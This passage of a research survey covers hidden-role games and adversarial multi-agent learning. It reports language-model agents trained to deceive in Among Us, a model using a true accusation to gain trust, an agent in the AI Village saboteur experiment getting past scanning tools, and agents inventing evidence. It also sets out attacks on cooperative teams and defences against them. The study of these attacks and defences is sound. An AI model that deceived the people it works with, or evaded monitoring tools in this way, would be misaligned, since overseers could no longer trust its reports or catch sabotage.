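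Simple public rules may still help. *Vote-Left* (2026) studies The Traitors, a televised game similar to Mafia. The honest players follow a fixed voting rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and switch to random voting late in the game. This plan is an equilibrium if there is one traitor. With two or more, the early part of the plan is self-enforcing, but the proof does not cover late stages that last several rounds, when earlier votes may contain clues about who the traitors are.

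### One traitor at matching pennies

Carminati and colleagues use a version of matching pennies to show the value of private messages. Chance secretly makes one of $n$ players the traitor. All the players then choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The honest side wins only if all $n$ choices match, including the traitor's.

If everyone knew who the traitor was, the honest players could all follow a secret coin flip, and the traitor would match them half the time despite trying not to. If they do not know and cannot talk, the best they can do is choose at random, and all the choices match with probability $1/2^{n-1}$.

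Public discussion does not help the honest players. The traitor can talk like an honest player until the discussion ends, work out whether the others are more likely to all play 0 or all play 1, and play the opposite. The honest players still randomize separately, so they face the same limit as teammates without a secret coin in the left-or-right game.

With private messages, the players can simulate a mediator that recommends a choice to each of them. The mediator picks at random from the $2n+2$ sets of recommendations in which at most one player's recommendation differs from the rest. In effect, it sometimes guesses who the traitor is and gives that player a different recommendation from everyone else.

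Suppose the traitor receives a 0. There are $n+1$ equally likely possibilities: all the others have 0, all the others have 1, or exactly one of the $n-1$ others has 1. If exactly one has 1, the honest players lose because they do not match. If all have 0, they win if the traitor plays 0, and if all have 1, they win if the traitor plays 1. Whatever the traitor does, exactly one of the $n+1$ possibilities leads to an honest win.

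The traitor can also prevent any better result by following its recommendation with probability $1/(n+1)$ and doing the opposite otherwise. If the mediator gives everyone the same number, the honest side wins only when the traitor obeys. If it gives one player a different number, the honest side wins only if that player is the traitor and disobeys, which has a probability of:

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

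The table shows the honest side's chance of winning in groups of three sizes.

| Players | Everyone knows the traitor | Private messages | Public messages or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/512 |

Private messages make no difference with three players, because the mediator then picks from all eight possible sets, as if by flipping three separate coins. They matter more as the group grows, but they never make up for not knowing who the traitor is.

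### What not knowing costs in Avalon

Carminati and colleagues also worked out how much hidden roles can hurt the honest side in the worst case. If the honest side would be certain to win when it knows the roles, then when it doesn't, it can still guess who the traitors are and play as if the guess were right. With $k$ traitors among $n$ players and all combinations equally likely, the guess is right with probability $1/\binom{n}{k}$, so hidden roles reduce the honest side's chance of winning by a factor of at most $\binom{n}{k}$. That factor is 10 for two traitors among five players and 15 for two among six.

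Avalon is much easier for the loyal side than this. Carminati and colleagues calculated the exact chance that the loyal side wins when both sides play as well as possible and players can send private messages. Some versions include Mordred, a spy whom Merlin cannot see. Others add Percival, a loyal player who sees both Merlin and a spy called Morgana but cannot tell which is which.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
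|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 (30.0%) | 1/3 (33.3%) |
| Merlin | 2/3 (66.7%) | 3/4 (75.0%) |
| Merlin and Mordred | 731/1782 (41.0%) | 6543/12464 (52.5%) |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 (27.8%) | 99/340 (29.1%) |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 (55.8%) | Too large to solve |

With no special roles, the loyal players would always win if they knew who the spies were, because they could outvote the spies and send only loyal players on missions. When roles are hidden, the loyal players' win rate falls to 30% with five players.

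When Merlin sees both spies, the loyal side wins two thirds of its games, which is the most it could win even if the spies were exposed. It can't win more because the spies can always guess at random which of the three loyal players is Merlin, and be right a third of the time. Since the loyal side reaches this limit, its players can use what Merlin knows to win on missions every time without giving the spies any clue to Merlin's identity.

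With two Mordreds, the loyal side wins 27.8% of games, even though Merlin cannot see any spies. If Merlin were useless, the loyal side would be expected to win only 20%, because it would win the missions 30% of the time and protect Merlin in two thirds of those games. Merlin helps because his card differs from the other loyal cards, and the loyal players can exploit this difference much as they do the letters A and B.

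To get these results, Carminati and colleagues shrank a game from about $10^{56}$ positions to $10^8$ or fewer by removing redundant moves. They expect that people will not be able to understand most of the optimal strategies.

### Reading roles from actions

Learning agents can do well at Avalon without any messages. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole for the five-player game with Merlin. There are 60 ways to assign the roles, and DeepRole keeps a probability for each. It works as follows:

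1. At the start, it treats all 60 assignments as equally likely.
2. After each vote or mission, it calculates how likely the players would have been to act as they did under each assignment, and adjusts the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
3. It rules out every assignment that contradicts what has happened.
4. To choose its next action, it simulates the game many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. Neural networks estimate the chances of winning from later positions, so it does not have to simulate each game to the end.

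If $h$ is the public history and $\rho$ is an assignment of roles, the probability of $\rho$ is proportional to:

$$b(\rho)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\rho \text{ is possible given } h]\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_i(h,\rho)$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the starting probability, the middle term is 1 or 0, and $\pi_i(h,\rho)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have acted as it did if it had the role that $\rho$ assigns it.

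Suppose players A and B go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, which eliminates three of the ten possible pairs of spies. Bayes' rule alone would not eliminate these pairs because DeepRole calculates each player's probabilities separately. A loyal A and a loyal B would both have chosen success, but the separate calculations for A and B don't include the fact that somebody chose failure. If player C had voted against the mission, C would also become more likely to be Merlin.

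Without using data from human games, Serrino and colleagues trained 45 networks for different stages of the game, starting with the last stage and working backwards. They then put DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon and compared the results when DeepRole or a person took the fifth seat.

| Fifth player's role | With four DeepRoles: DeepRole | With four DeepRoles: human | With four humans: DeepRole | With four humans: human |
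|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 46.9% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Loyal | 34.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |

DeepRole had the higher win rate in every comparison. But it played only 80 games with four humans and was on the loyal side in 37 of those games, so its advantage as a loyal player with humans could be due to chance. The humans knew which player was DeepRole and could chat freely. DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages, so the humans could deceive it only through their actions.

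DeepRole's silence probably lowered the loyal side's win rate. When all five players were DeepRole, the loyal side won 34.4% of games, about half of the 66.7% that Carminati and colleagues later showed to be possible with private messages. Part of this gap may come from imperfect play, since DeepRole's planning method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players.

### Learning to vote and to speak

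DeepRole's designers gave it the rules of inference, but *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) tested whether agents could learn to identify a traitor from what they saw. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote begins when a crewmate witnesses an attack from far enough away, or after a fixed time. Players cannot talk, but for 25 steps before the final count they can see each other's votes and change their own.

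With ordinary actor-critic agents, the impostor came to dominate in all ten training runs, mostly by freezing everyone. Kopparapu and colleagues then also trained the agents to predict every player's role. They showed the true roles to the critic, but not to the part of the agent that chose actions. With these changes, the crewmates came to win mainly by voting out the impostor in three runs and mainly by collecting fuel in two. The impostor still dominated in the other five.

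In the runs they won, the crewmates learned to predict roles early in training. Once either side was winning easily, the other got too little useful feedback to catch up. In the two runs where the crewmates won by collecting fuel, they tended to work in pairs, and partners often cast the same final vote. But each set of agents had trained only together, so a crewmate might have learned the habits of one particular impostor.

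Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added conversation. They trained small language models to play a text version of the video game Among Us, again with four crewmates and one imposter. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes.

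A win or loss at the end says little about whether a particular message was useful, so Sarkar and colleagues added two kinds of feedback. For listening, they asked each crewmate after every message who the imposter was, and trained it towards the right answer. For speaking, they rewarded a crewmate according to how its message changed the others' beliefs. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter, the reward is:

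$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'}$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates give the true imposter 20%, 30% and 40% before a message and 50%, 30% and 60% after it, the speaker earns $1.4-0.9=0.5$. Imposters get the opposite reward, so they learn to mislead.

These crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's usual rewards. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added less. Sarkar and colleagues then trained the imposters and crewmates against each other in turn. The crewmates' win rate against imposters trained to beat them settled between 51% and 56%.

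The imposters learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse somebody else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. But the crewmates also often invented evidence against the real imposter because it won votes. This helped them, but it also made a false statement weaker evidence that the speaker was a traitor.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to use silence to identify one another. Only the imposter spoke, so they voted out whoever said anything and won almost every game. This worked because the imposter was not yet learning, so it had in effect committed to a strategy before the crewmates chose theirs. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such private conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others could not rely on it to follow them.

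### Stronger language models in 2026

Rewarding wins alone was also unreliable for larger models. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player this way while the others stayed fixed. Its win rate in Werewolf reached 88% during training but ended at 38%, and in Avalon it rose only from 23% to 39%. The exception was the Assassin, the spy who guesses Merlin's identity. The Assassin's reward depends heavily on a single judgment, and the model learned to say little and concentrate on the final guess.

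Training models directly to identify each player's side worked better. When rewarded for doing this from a transcript, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 55% to 78% accuracy in Avalon. Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to play every honest role, rewarding it for identifying roles and for getting the group to vote as it intended. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to 65–75% in Avalon.

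A persuasive player who suspects the wrong person can lead the whole group to the wrong vote. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues asked models to plan how to influence the other players, to write down their beliefs about each player's role, or to do both. One small model won 21% of its Werewolf games as the honest side without these instructions, 12% when it only planned its influence, and 34% when it did both.

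He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with rewards based on game outcomes. They combined these rewards with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, and this may have given their model a better starting point. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 33% to 81% against a much larger model on the three games used in training.

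More capable models may also be better at playing the traitor. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating, which implies that it would win about 92% of games against Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The rating combines play on both sides, so it does not show whether deception or detection improved more.

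One of the games shows how traitors can turn accurate evidence to their advantage. GPT-6 Astra played the evil team, whose leader pretended to have a role that detects evil players. A teammate whom the team no longer needed alive suggested that the leader accuse him. The good players executed him, and one of them used a genuine power to confirm that he had been evil. The leader became the most trusted player in the game and won. The leader used a true accusation to deceive the good players, much as the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept its promises until it was ready to break one.

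### When the group suspects an innocent player

False suspicion of honest agents helps the traitors. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a 2026 experiment in the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, in which twelve language-model agents developed a computer game together. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and those that rolled a 1 became saboteurs until the next day. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the game. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect for the rest of that day.

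Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each deceived the group undetected on their second attempt. The other agents had built tools to scan new code for words related to eggs, and Opus 4.6 got around them by drawing an egg-like shape instead. The group caught four other saboteurs: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Haiku had announced its plan in the group chat. The agents had unequal chances at sabotage, and some never became saboteurs, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

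GPT-5 was innocent throughout. Technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day, which made the others wary. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was guilty and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of its scripts. Every other agent believed this, and they voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5. The group lost an honest worker for the day. Their agreement added no evidence of guilt because they all relied on the same invented clue. Tekofsky also notes that more capable agents sometimes mistook weaker agents' errors for sabotage.

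How a group talks can affect how well it finds traitors. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports experiments by Huang and Xiao in which language models played Mafia. In all nine combinations they tested with 8 to 46 players, the honest players identified traitors better when everyone spoke at the same time than when nobody spoke. Most of this advantage disappeared when players took turns, possibly because they could then adjust their stories to what others had just said. With 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that could not talk.

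Experience did not necessarily help either. Groups that carried forward notes on strategy from 60 previous generations did worse than groups with no notes.

### Does the skill transfer to unfamiliar traitors?

A player that has learned to catch one kind of traitor may have learned only that traitor's habits. DeepRole is encouraging because it trained entirely against itself and still did well among people. Its beliefs about who the spies were quickly approached the truth in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often not identified them in games where three missions failed.

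Zhang and colleagues tested their honest team in nine-player Werewolf against nine language models playing the wolves, with 100 games against each. The honest team won between 72% and 96% of its games, depending on the opponent. It did worst against Kimi-K2.5, where it voted out only 62% of the wolves, compared with 91% against the easiest opponent. These are strong results, but the wolves could not learn from earlier games how the honest team behaved.

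Generalizing to new games is harder than generalizing to new opponents. The model trained by He and colleagues improved by 48 percentage points on the games it had trained on, but by only 15 on three others, from 39% to 54%. That is still more than the roughly 6 points gained from better prompts. Some of what the model learned therefore applies to hidden-role games in general, but much of it seems to depend on the particular game.

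Traitors that keep learning are probably the hardest test. In a small game with a single imposter, Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates still won slightly more than half of their games against imposters trained to beat them. Zhang and colleagues' honest players all used the same model and could have learned to recognize one another by their style of speech. A wolf unfamiliar with them would not know that style, but one that trained against them could learn to imitate it.

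## How do adversaries exploit a trained team, and which defences work?

Hidden-role games include traitors from the start, so honest agents that train on them learn to expect betrayal. Most cooperative agents train only with partners rewarded for the team's success. If an adversary later takes control of one member or alters its messages, the others will never have trained with a hostile teammate.

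### Why cooperative training leaves a team exposed

An agent that trains with loyal partners learns which actions work when everyone cooperates. For example, if an approaching teammate always helps, a wounded agent can safely learn to retreat and let the teammate fight. The agent never learns what to do when a teammate approaches and then does nothing, because this never happens in training.

Designers often freeze the agents' policies once training ends, which makes the adversary's task easier. If $\pi$ stands for the fixed policies of the loyal members, $\hat\pi$ for the adversary's policy and $J$ for the team's expected reward, the adversary has to solve:

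$$\min_{\hat\pi} J(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

Attacking a trained team with fixed policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. The loyal members are part of an environment that does not change as the adversary learns, so the adversary avoids the main difficulty of independent learning, which is that other agents change their behaviour at the same time. It can look for a best response by trial and error, without knowing how the team's neural networks work.

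### One bad member, or several

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests how much harm a single team member can do. The adversary controls one agent and can influence the others only through that agent's visible behaviour. It learns to steer them towards choices that are bad for the whole team, which Li and colleagues compare to a minority swaying a majority.

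The new attack was tested on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under four earlier kinds of attack, the adversary moved away and the other robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the other robots left the group and joined the adversary.

The new attack was also stronger than competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the adversary's team lost much more than the help of one soldier. The adversary's influence split the team into two groups, and the group that arrived first faced the whole enemy force alone. The soldiers also spread their fire over many targets instead of destroying them one at a time.

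*CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with two, three or four malicious members on four StarCraft maps. When the malicious members shared what they saw, they earned 0.07% to 6.47% more reward than in the strongest attack without sharing. The number of attackers mattered more. On one map, the best score for attackers that did not share rose by about 27% when their number increased from two to four.

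Adversaries can also have trouble coordinating. In one case, four attackers that did not share information earned less than three did, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the attackers getting in one another's way. Niu and colleagues also tested attackers that behaved normally most of the time, or that had some members gather information while others attacked. These attackers were harder to distinguish from loyal members but did less damage than attackers that shared information and attacked constantly.

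### False messages

An adversary can also do harm through what it tells its teammates. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of 6 or 16 agents to share information in a grid world. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained it to maximise only its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they resumed training the other members.

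The table shows the average reward of the loyal members.

| Task | All loyal, with messages | All loyal, no messages | Selfish member, silent | Selfish member, sending messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every cell | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visit every cell on one side | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach assigned goals | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

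The selfish agent earned 112% to 229% more reward when it could send messages. In all three tasks, the loyal members did worse when they received its messages than an all-loyal team that could not communicate.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to decode the information in each message about the sender's surroundings. They found that the loyal agents' messages were accurate and the selfish agent's were false, although nobody had told it to lie. Lying helped it because the agents were competing for cells or space. When the selfish agent had its own area and nothing to compete for, communication made no difference.

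Retraining the loyal agents restored most of the team's reward and left the selfish agent with less reward than its partners. But the selfish agent had already learned its deceptive strategy before the loyal agents adapted to it. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to study what happens when both sides keep learning together.

### Misleading an agent while it explores

Continuing to learn can create a different weakness. An agent often learns by making small random changes to its action and observing the effect on its reward. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that an opponent with some information about those changes can bias this process.

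Suppose two firms share a road and each tries to minimize its delivery costs. One firm randomly sends slightly more or fewer trucks to see how its costs change. If the other firm learns of each change in time and adjusts its own traffic to match, the first firm will mistake the effect of its rival's trucks for the effect of its own.

In a simple version with one number per player, let $J_1$ be the victim's cost, $x_1$ its action and $x_2$ the deceiver's action. On average, the victim estimates the effect of its own action as approximately:

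$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1}+c\,\Gamma\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the second is the error. In the error term, $\Gamma$ measures how closely the leaked information tracks the victim's random changes, and $c$ measures how strongly the deceiver responds to that information. Making the random changes smaller does not remove the error. Tang and colleagues proved that, in a class of two-player games with a single equilibrium, learning then settles close to a different point if the deceiver's response is not too strong.

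In the example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver receives a noisy signal in 75% of rounds. The victim uses about 28% less of the resources than in the original equilibrium. The deceiver's cost falls by about 1.15, and the victim's, calculated with the same formula, rises by about 0.8.

Three simple countermeasures each brought play back close to the original equilibrium: the victim draws a new random change after the leak, the victim privately reverses the change half the time, or the deceiver receives its information one round late. As with the secret coin, the randomness protects a player only if the opponent cannot see it in time to use it.

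### Judging partners by what they do

If any teammate might be hostile, an agent has to decide how far to rely on each one. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game with hidden types. At the start of each episode, every agent is either cooperative or an adversary, and the type $\theta$ specifies which agents are adversaries. An adversary may take any action. The cooperative agents know neither the type nor the adversary's policy.

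One way to prepare is to choose the policy that does best on average over the possible types, weighted by their starting odds $p(\theta)$. Game theorists call this the *ex ante* approach. With $V_\theta$ for the team's expected reward when the type is $\theta$, the policy solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big]$$

The alternative, called *ex interim*, is to act on what has happened so far. Each agent uses its history of observations and actions, $H$, to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then solves:

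$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big]$$

Suppose an agent can either act alone for 6 points or join a partner in an attack that earns 10 points if the partner is loyal and nothing if it is hostile. If a quarter of partners are hostile, joining earns 7.5 points on average, so an agent that considers only the starting odds always joins.

Now suppose the agent can first watch the partner, and that 60% of hostile partners and 10% of loyal ones wander off. By Bayes' rule, a partner that wanders off is hostile with probability:

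$$\frac{0.25\times0.6}{0.25\times0.6+0.75\times0.1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Joining this partner would earn only 3.3 points on average, so the agent should act alone. If the partner stays, the probability that it is hostile falls to about 13%, so the agent should join. Following this rule raises the average reward from 7.5 to 8.1.

The advantage is not guaranteed early on, because a third of the partners that the agent abandons in this example are loyal. The calculation also assumes that hostile partners wander off 60% of the time, but a clever adversary could avoid doing so until it was ready to attack.

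Li and colleagues proved that acting on updated beliefs is at least as good as the average-case approach against a worst-case adversary, but only as time goes to infinity. By then, the agents' beliefs have settled on the adversary's true type, and the best policy for that type cannot do worse than a compromise between several types. The theorem does not cover how long this takes or how much the team loses in the meantime.

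It also requires a finite number of types, each with some chance of occurring at the start, and the type cannot change during an episode. The model assumes a single attacker. If the attacker could move from one agent to another, evidence against the first agent would make the team distrust it even after it had become loyal.

Bayes' rule requires knowing how each type of agent would behave, which a deployed agent does not know. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the beliefs from an agent's history, with the true types as training targets. The adversary learns faster than the team during training, so the team always practises against something close to a best response.

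They tested the method in three settings:

- **A matrix game** that rewards agents for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another.
- **A foraging game** in which four agents collect food on a 12-by-12 grid.
- **A StarCraft battle** of four soldiers against three, which becomes three against three when one soldier turns hostile.

The researchers then froze each team and trained a new adversary to exploit it, taking control of each member in turn. In all three settings, the belief-based agents earned close to the highest reward possible under attack, and about as much as agents that knew the true types. With no adversary, the belief-based agents did about as well as agents trained purely to cooperate.

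The agents' behaviour in StarCraft helps explain the difference. Agents trained for the average case sometimes retreated when wounded because a hostile teammate was moving towards them as if to help, which left another wounded soldier exposed. The belief-based agents had learned which teammates would cooperate. They concentrated their fire, and healthy soldiers moved forward to shield wounded ones.

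### Training against exploiters

Some members harm a team by taking more than their share, without wanting it to fail. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies six agents that share a resource for 100 rounds. Each round, one unit is available and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they share the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

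A team that tries to be fair can yield every time, and the rules will divide the resource evenly. But a free-rider that always claims would take everything from such a team. If one poor agent contests the claim, the conflict wastes a fraction $c$ of the resource and each of the two gets $(1-c)/2$, so the poor agent gains and the free-rider loses. When $c$ is 0.5, each gets a quarter of the resource.

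The exploitation ratio compares the free-riders' share of the delivered resource with their fair share. If $\mathcal D$ is the set of $n$ free-riders among $N$ agents, and $u_i$ is what agent $i$ receives, the ratio is:

$$\rho=\frac{N\sum_{i\in\mathcal D}u_i}{n\sum_i u_i}$$

A ratio of 1 is fair. A lone free-rider that takes everything from a team of six has a ratio of 6.

Savcı trained agents to estimate from public behaviour how many others were free-riding, and to contest only as much as necessary. Some trained against a static free-rider that always claimed, and others against a growing pool of exploiters, each trained as a best response to an earlier version of the team. A new free-rider then learned to exploit each finished team. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of training runs and shows how agents trained against learned exploiters did against a free-rider that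 always claimed.

| Fraction wasted, $c$ | Trained against a static free-rider | Trained against learned exploiters | Trained against learned exploiters, facing constant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Training against learned exploiters reduced a new learner's share of the resource from about a third to between 20% and 25%, compared with a fair share of about 17%. It was important that the exploiter learned, but at the two lower levels of waste, Savcı found no clear difference between using one exploiter that learned alongside the team, several of them, or a pool of past exploiters.

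The last column shows that this protection is limited. Early claims led to retaliation, so the new learners hardly claimed in the first three quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last. Like the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, they waited until there was little time left to punish them. But a free-rider that claims regardless of the consequences cannot be deterred. When most of a contested unit goes to waste, its opponents also gain very little by contesting, and the free-rider took almost two thirds of what remained.

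### Why a lone free-rider gained more than a group

In further tests, agents that had trained with up to four free-riders faced one, two or three free-riders that had learned a shared strategy. With 90% waste, the ratio was 1.60 for one free-rider, 1.05 for two and 1.00 for three. The pattern was similar at the other waste levels.

Savcı's explanation is that free-riders take what the others give up. With more free-riders, fewer agents yield and more compete for the surplus. The ratio also has a lower maximum for groups, since three free-riders among six agents can at most double their fair share. This limit doesn't fully explain the difference, because the lone free-rider's total gain was also larger. It took about 10 percentage points more of the resource than its fair share, while the three together took almost nothing extra.

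A lone free-rider is also harder to notice in a large team. Savcı moved agents trained in a team of six to a team of 48 without retraining. With 90% waste, a lone free-rider took about 42% of the delivered resource, roughly 20 times its fair share, because the others barely reacted for the first 30 rounds. When the number of free-riders grew in proportion to the team, the defence worked at least as well as before.

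Adding a network component to identify the single most suspicious agent cut the lone free-rider's ratio from 20.2 to 6.9. Faster detection cannot eliminate the problem. If the free-rider takes one whole unit before the others react, and they then contest every round, the remaining 99 rounds deliver only 9.9 units in total. The first unit is then 9% of all units delivered, more than four times a fair share of 2%.

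### Outvoting false messages

A team can sometimes protect itself without working out who is lying. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages, and the adversary may change up to $C$ of them in any way. The defence requires $C$ to be less than half of $N-1$.

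It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step and learns to act on them.
2. After training, it considers every possible set of $k$ messages and works out what it would do if it had received only that set.
3. It takes the most common answer. If the action is a quantity such as speed, it takes the median.

For the median, the guarantee holds if more than half of the sets contain no false messages:

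$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Suppose an agent in a team of nine receives eight messages, two of them false. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, 15 contain only honest ones, which is more than half, so the condition holds. It fails for sets of three, because only 20 of the 56 are entirely honest. If the agent considers one message at a time, it can tolerate three false messages, because five of the eight are still honest.

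The median must then lie between two values that the agent might have chosen from honest messages alone. If some honest sets lead to a speed of 40 miles an hour and others to 50, the agent will choose a speed in that range. But a middle value can be dangerous. If a drone would pass a tree on the left based on eight honest pairs, on the right based on seven, and fly straight ahead based on any of the 13 pairs that include a false message, the median is straight ahead, into the tree.

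When actions are discrete, the winning action needs more votes than there are sets with a false message. In the nine-agent example, that means at least 14 of the 28 votes, so at least one entirely honest pair must have supported the action. The agent can check this condition at every step if it knows the maximum number of messages that could be false.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with nine agents that looked for food and ten that managed stocks of goods. Adversaries learned to send the messages that hurt a chosen agent most. Agents without a defence lost much of their reward, and in some cases would have done better by ignoring all messages. Agents that voted on pairs of messages earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none. With three false messages, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still earned more than the undefended agents.

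An earlier defence, *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), also trains the team to deal with false messages, treating communication as a two-player zero-sum game. According to Sun and colleagues, it learns to detect a suspicious message and reconstruct its correct content, but it handles only one false message and offers no guarantee against an attacker that adapts.

Voting works because honest messages usually contain overlapping information. If only one agent has seen an intruder, its warning may be outvoted even if it is accurate. The guarantee also doesn't cover small teams. In the earlier example of three patrol robots, each robot receives only two messages, so even one false report is too many.

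### What caution costs

A defence is of limited use if the team performs badly when everyone is loyal. In Sun and colleagues' method, agents that used larger sets of messages had more information for each decision and earned more when nobody lied, but they were more vulnerable when somebody did. Considering every set also takes more computation, although an agent in a team of ten has only 36 pairs to check. Larger teams can check a random sample of sets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

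Agents can suffer extreme losses when they cannot adjust their caution to the situation. Savcı tested an existing method for training fair agents, and the agents ended up claiming the resource in every round. No free-rider could exploit them, but at the highest level of waste they destroyed 90% of the resource even when all were loyal. Agents trained with another method always yielded, which wasted nothing but let a free-rider take everything.

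Savcı's own agents delivered about 98% of the resource when nobody was free-riding, and between 83% and 96% when facing a learned exploiter. They avoided most of the losses that caution can cause because they contested only after seeing suspicious behaviour. The belief-based agents in StarCraft did well with loyal partners for a similar reason. In both cases, caution did little harm because the agents could observe their partners' actions and had time to respond.

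Adversarial training alone did not produce this balance. When Savcı gave the existing methods the same training against learned exploiters, none was both efficient and hard to exploit once the waste exceeded 30%. Sun and colleagues found that agents trained against learned liars were no more robust than undefended agents, because false messages could take almost any form and the training could not prepare the agents for them.

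### Adversaries unlike those met in training

The belief-based agents handled unfamiliar problems fairly well. Li and colleagues tested them with a teammate that acted at random, one whose observations contained errors, and adversaries that had learned to attack other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, they earned about 6% more reward than the other methods in the matrix and foraging games and 25% more in StarCraft.

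Agents trained with a hostile teammate could also cope with faulty observations, even though they had never trained with them. Faulty observations affect a team only by changing what the faulty member does, and these agents had already learned to deal with bad actions. But agents trained to cope with faulty observations could not cope with a hostile teammate. It therefore seems better to train against the more general threat, although a team may not know which one that is.

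In Savcı's results, the agents that looked safest against a learned exploiter, with a ratio of 1.20, were the most exploitable by an opponent that claimed every time. A more sophisticated adversary is not always more dangerous, so a defence needs testing against opponents that follow a fixed rule as well as learned ones.

A guarantee such as Sun and colleagues' avoids this problem within its limits, because it covers every possible false message, including ones nobody has thought of. But it covers only messages, so it doesn't protect against a hostile member that reports honestly and then moves to the wrong place.

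Defences are also largely untested against several hostile members acting together. Li and colleagues trained and tested their belief-based agents against one attacker at a time, while Niu and colleagues tested colluding attackers only against teams with no defence. An agent that has learned to look for one attacker might dismiss the evidence against a second, or blame a loyal member that two attackers had isolated.

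## Do language-model agents keep their alliances?

Most agents in the earlier experiments learned one game by playing it many times. A language-model agent usually starts without any training in the game. It has already been trained on a vast amount of text and then further trained as a helpful assistant, and a written prompt gives it the rules and its goal. It negotiates in ordinary words, so its messages have meaning from the first move.

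Tonini and Galke (2025) note that language models are typically cooperative by default because of how developers train them, though competition may change this. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied a game about sharing a network and another about competing firms. Over several rounds, the models tended to cooperate instead of settling at a Nash equilibrium, as long as the game was not zero-sum.

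A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays. It can read the record of the current game and react to a betrayal, but it usually starts the next game with no memory of the betrayal, so an agent that breaks a promise faces no penalty for it in later games.

### A conquest game with private deals

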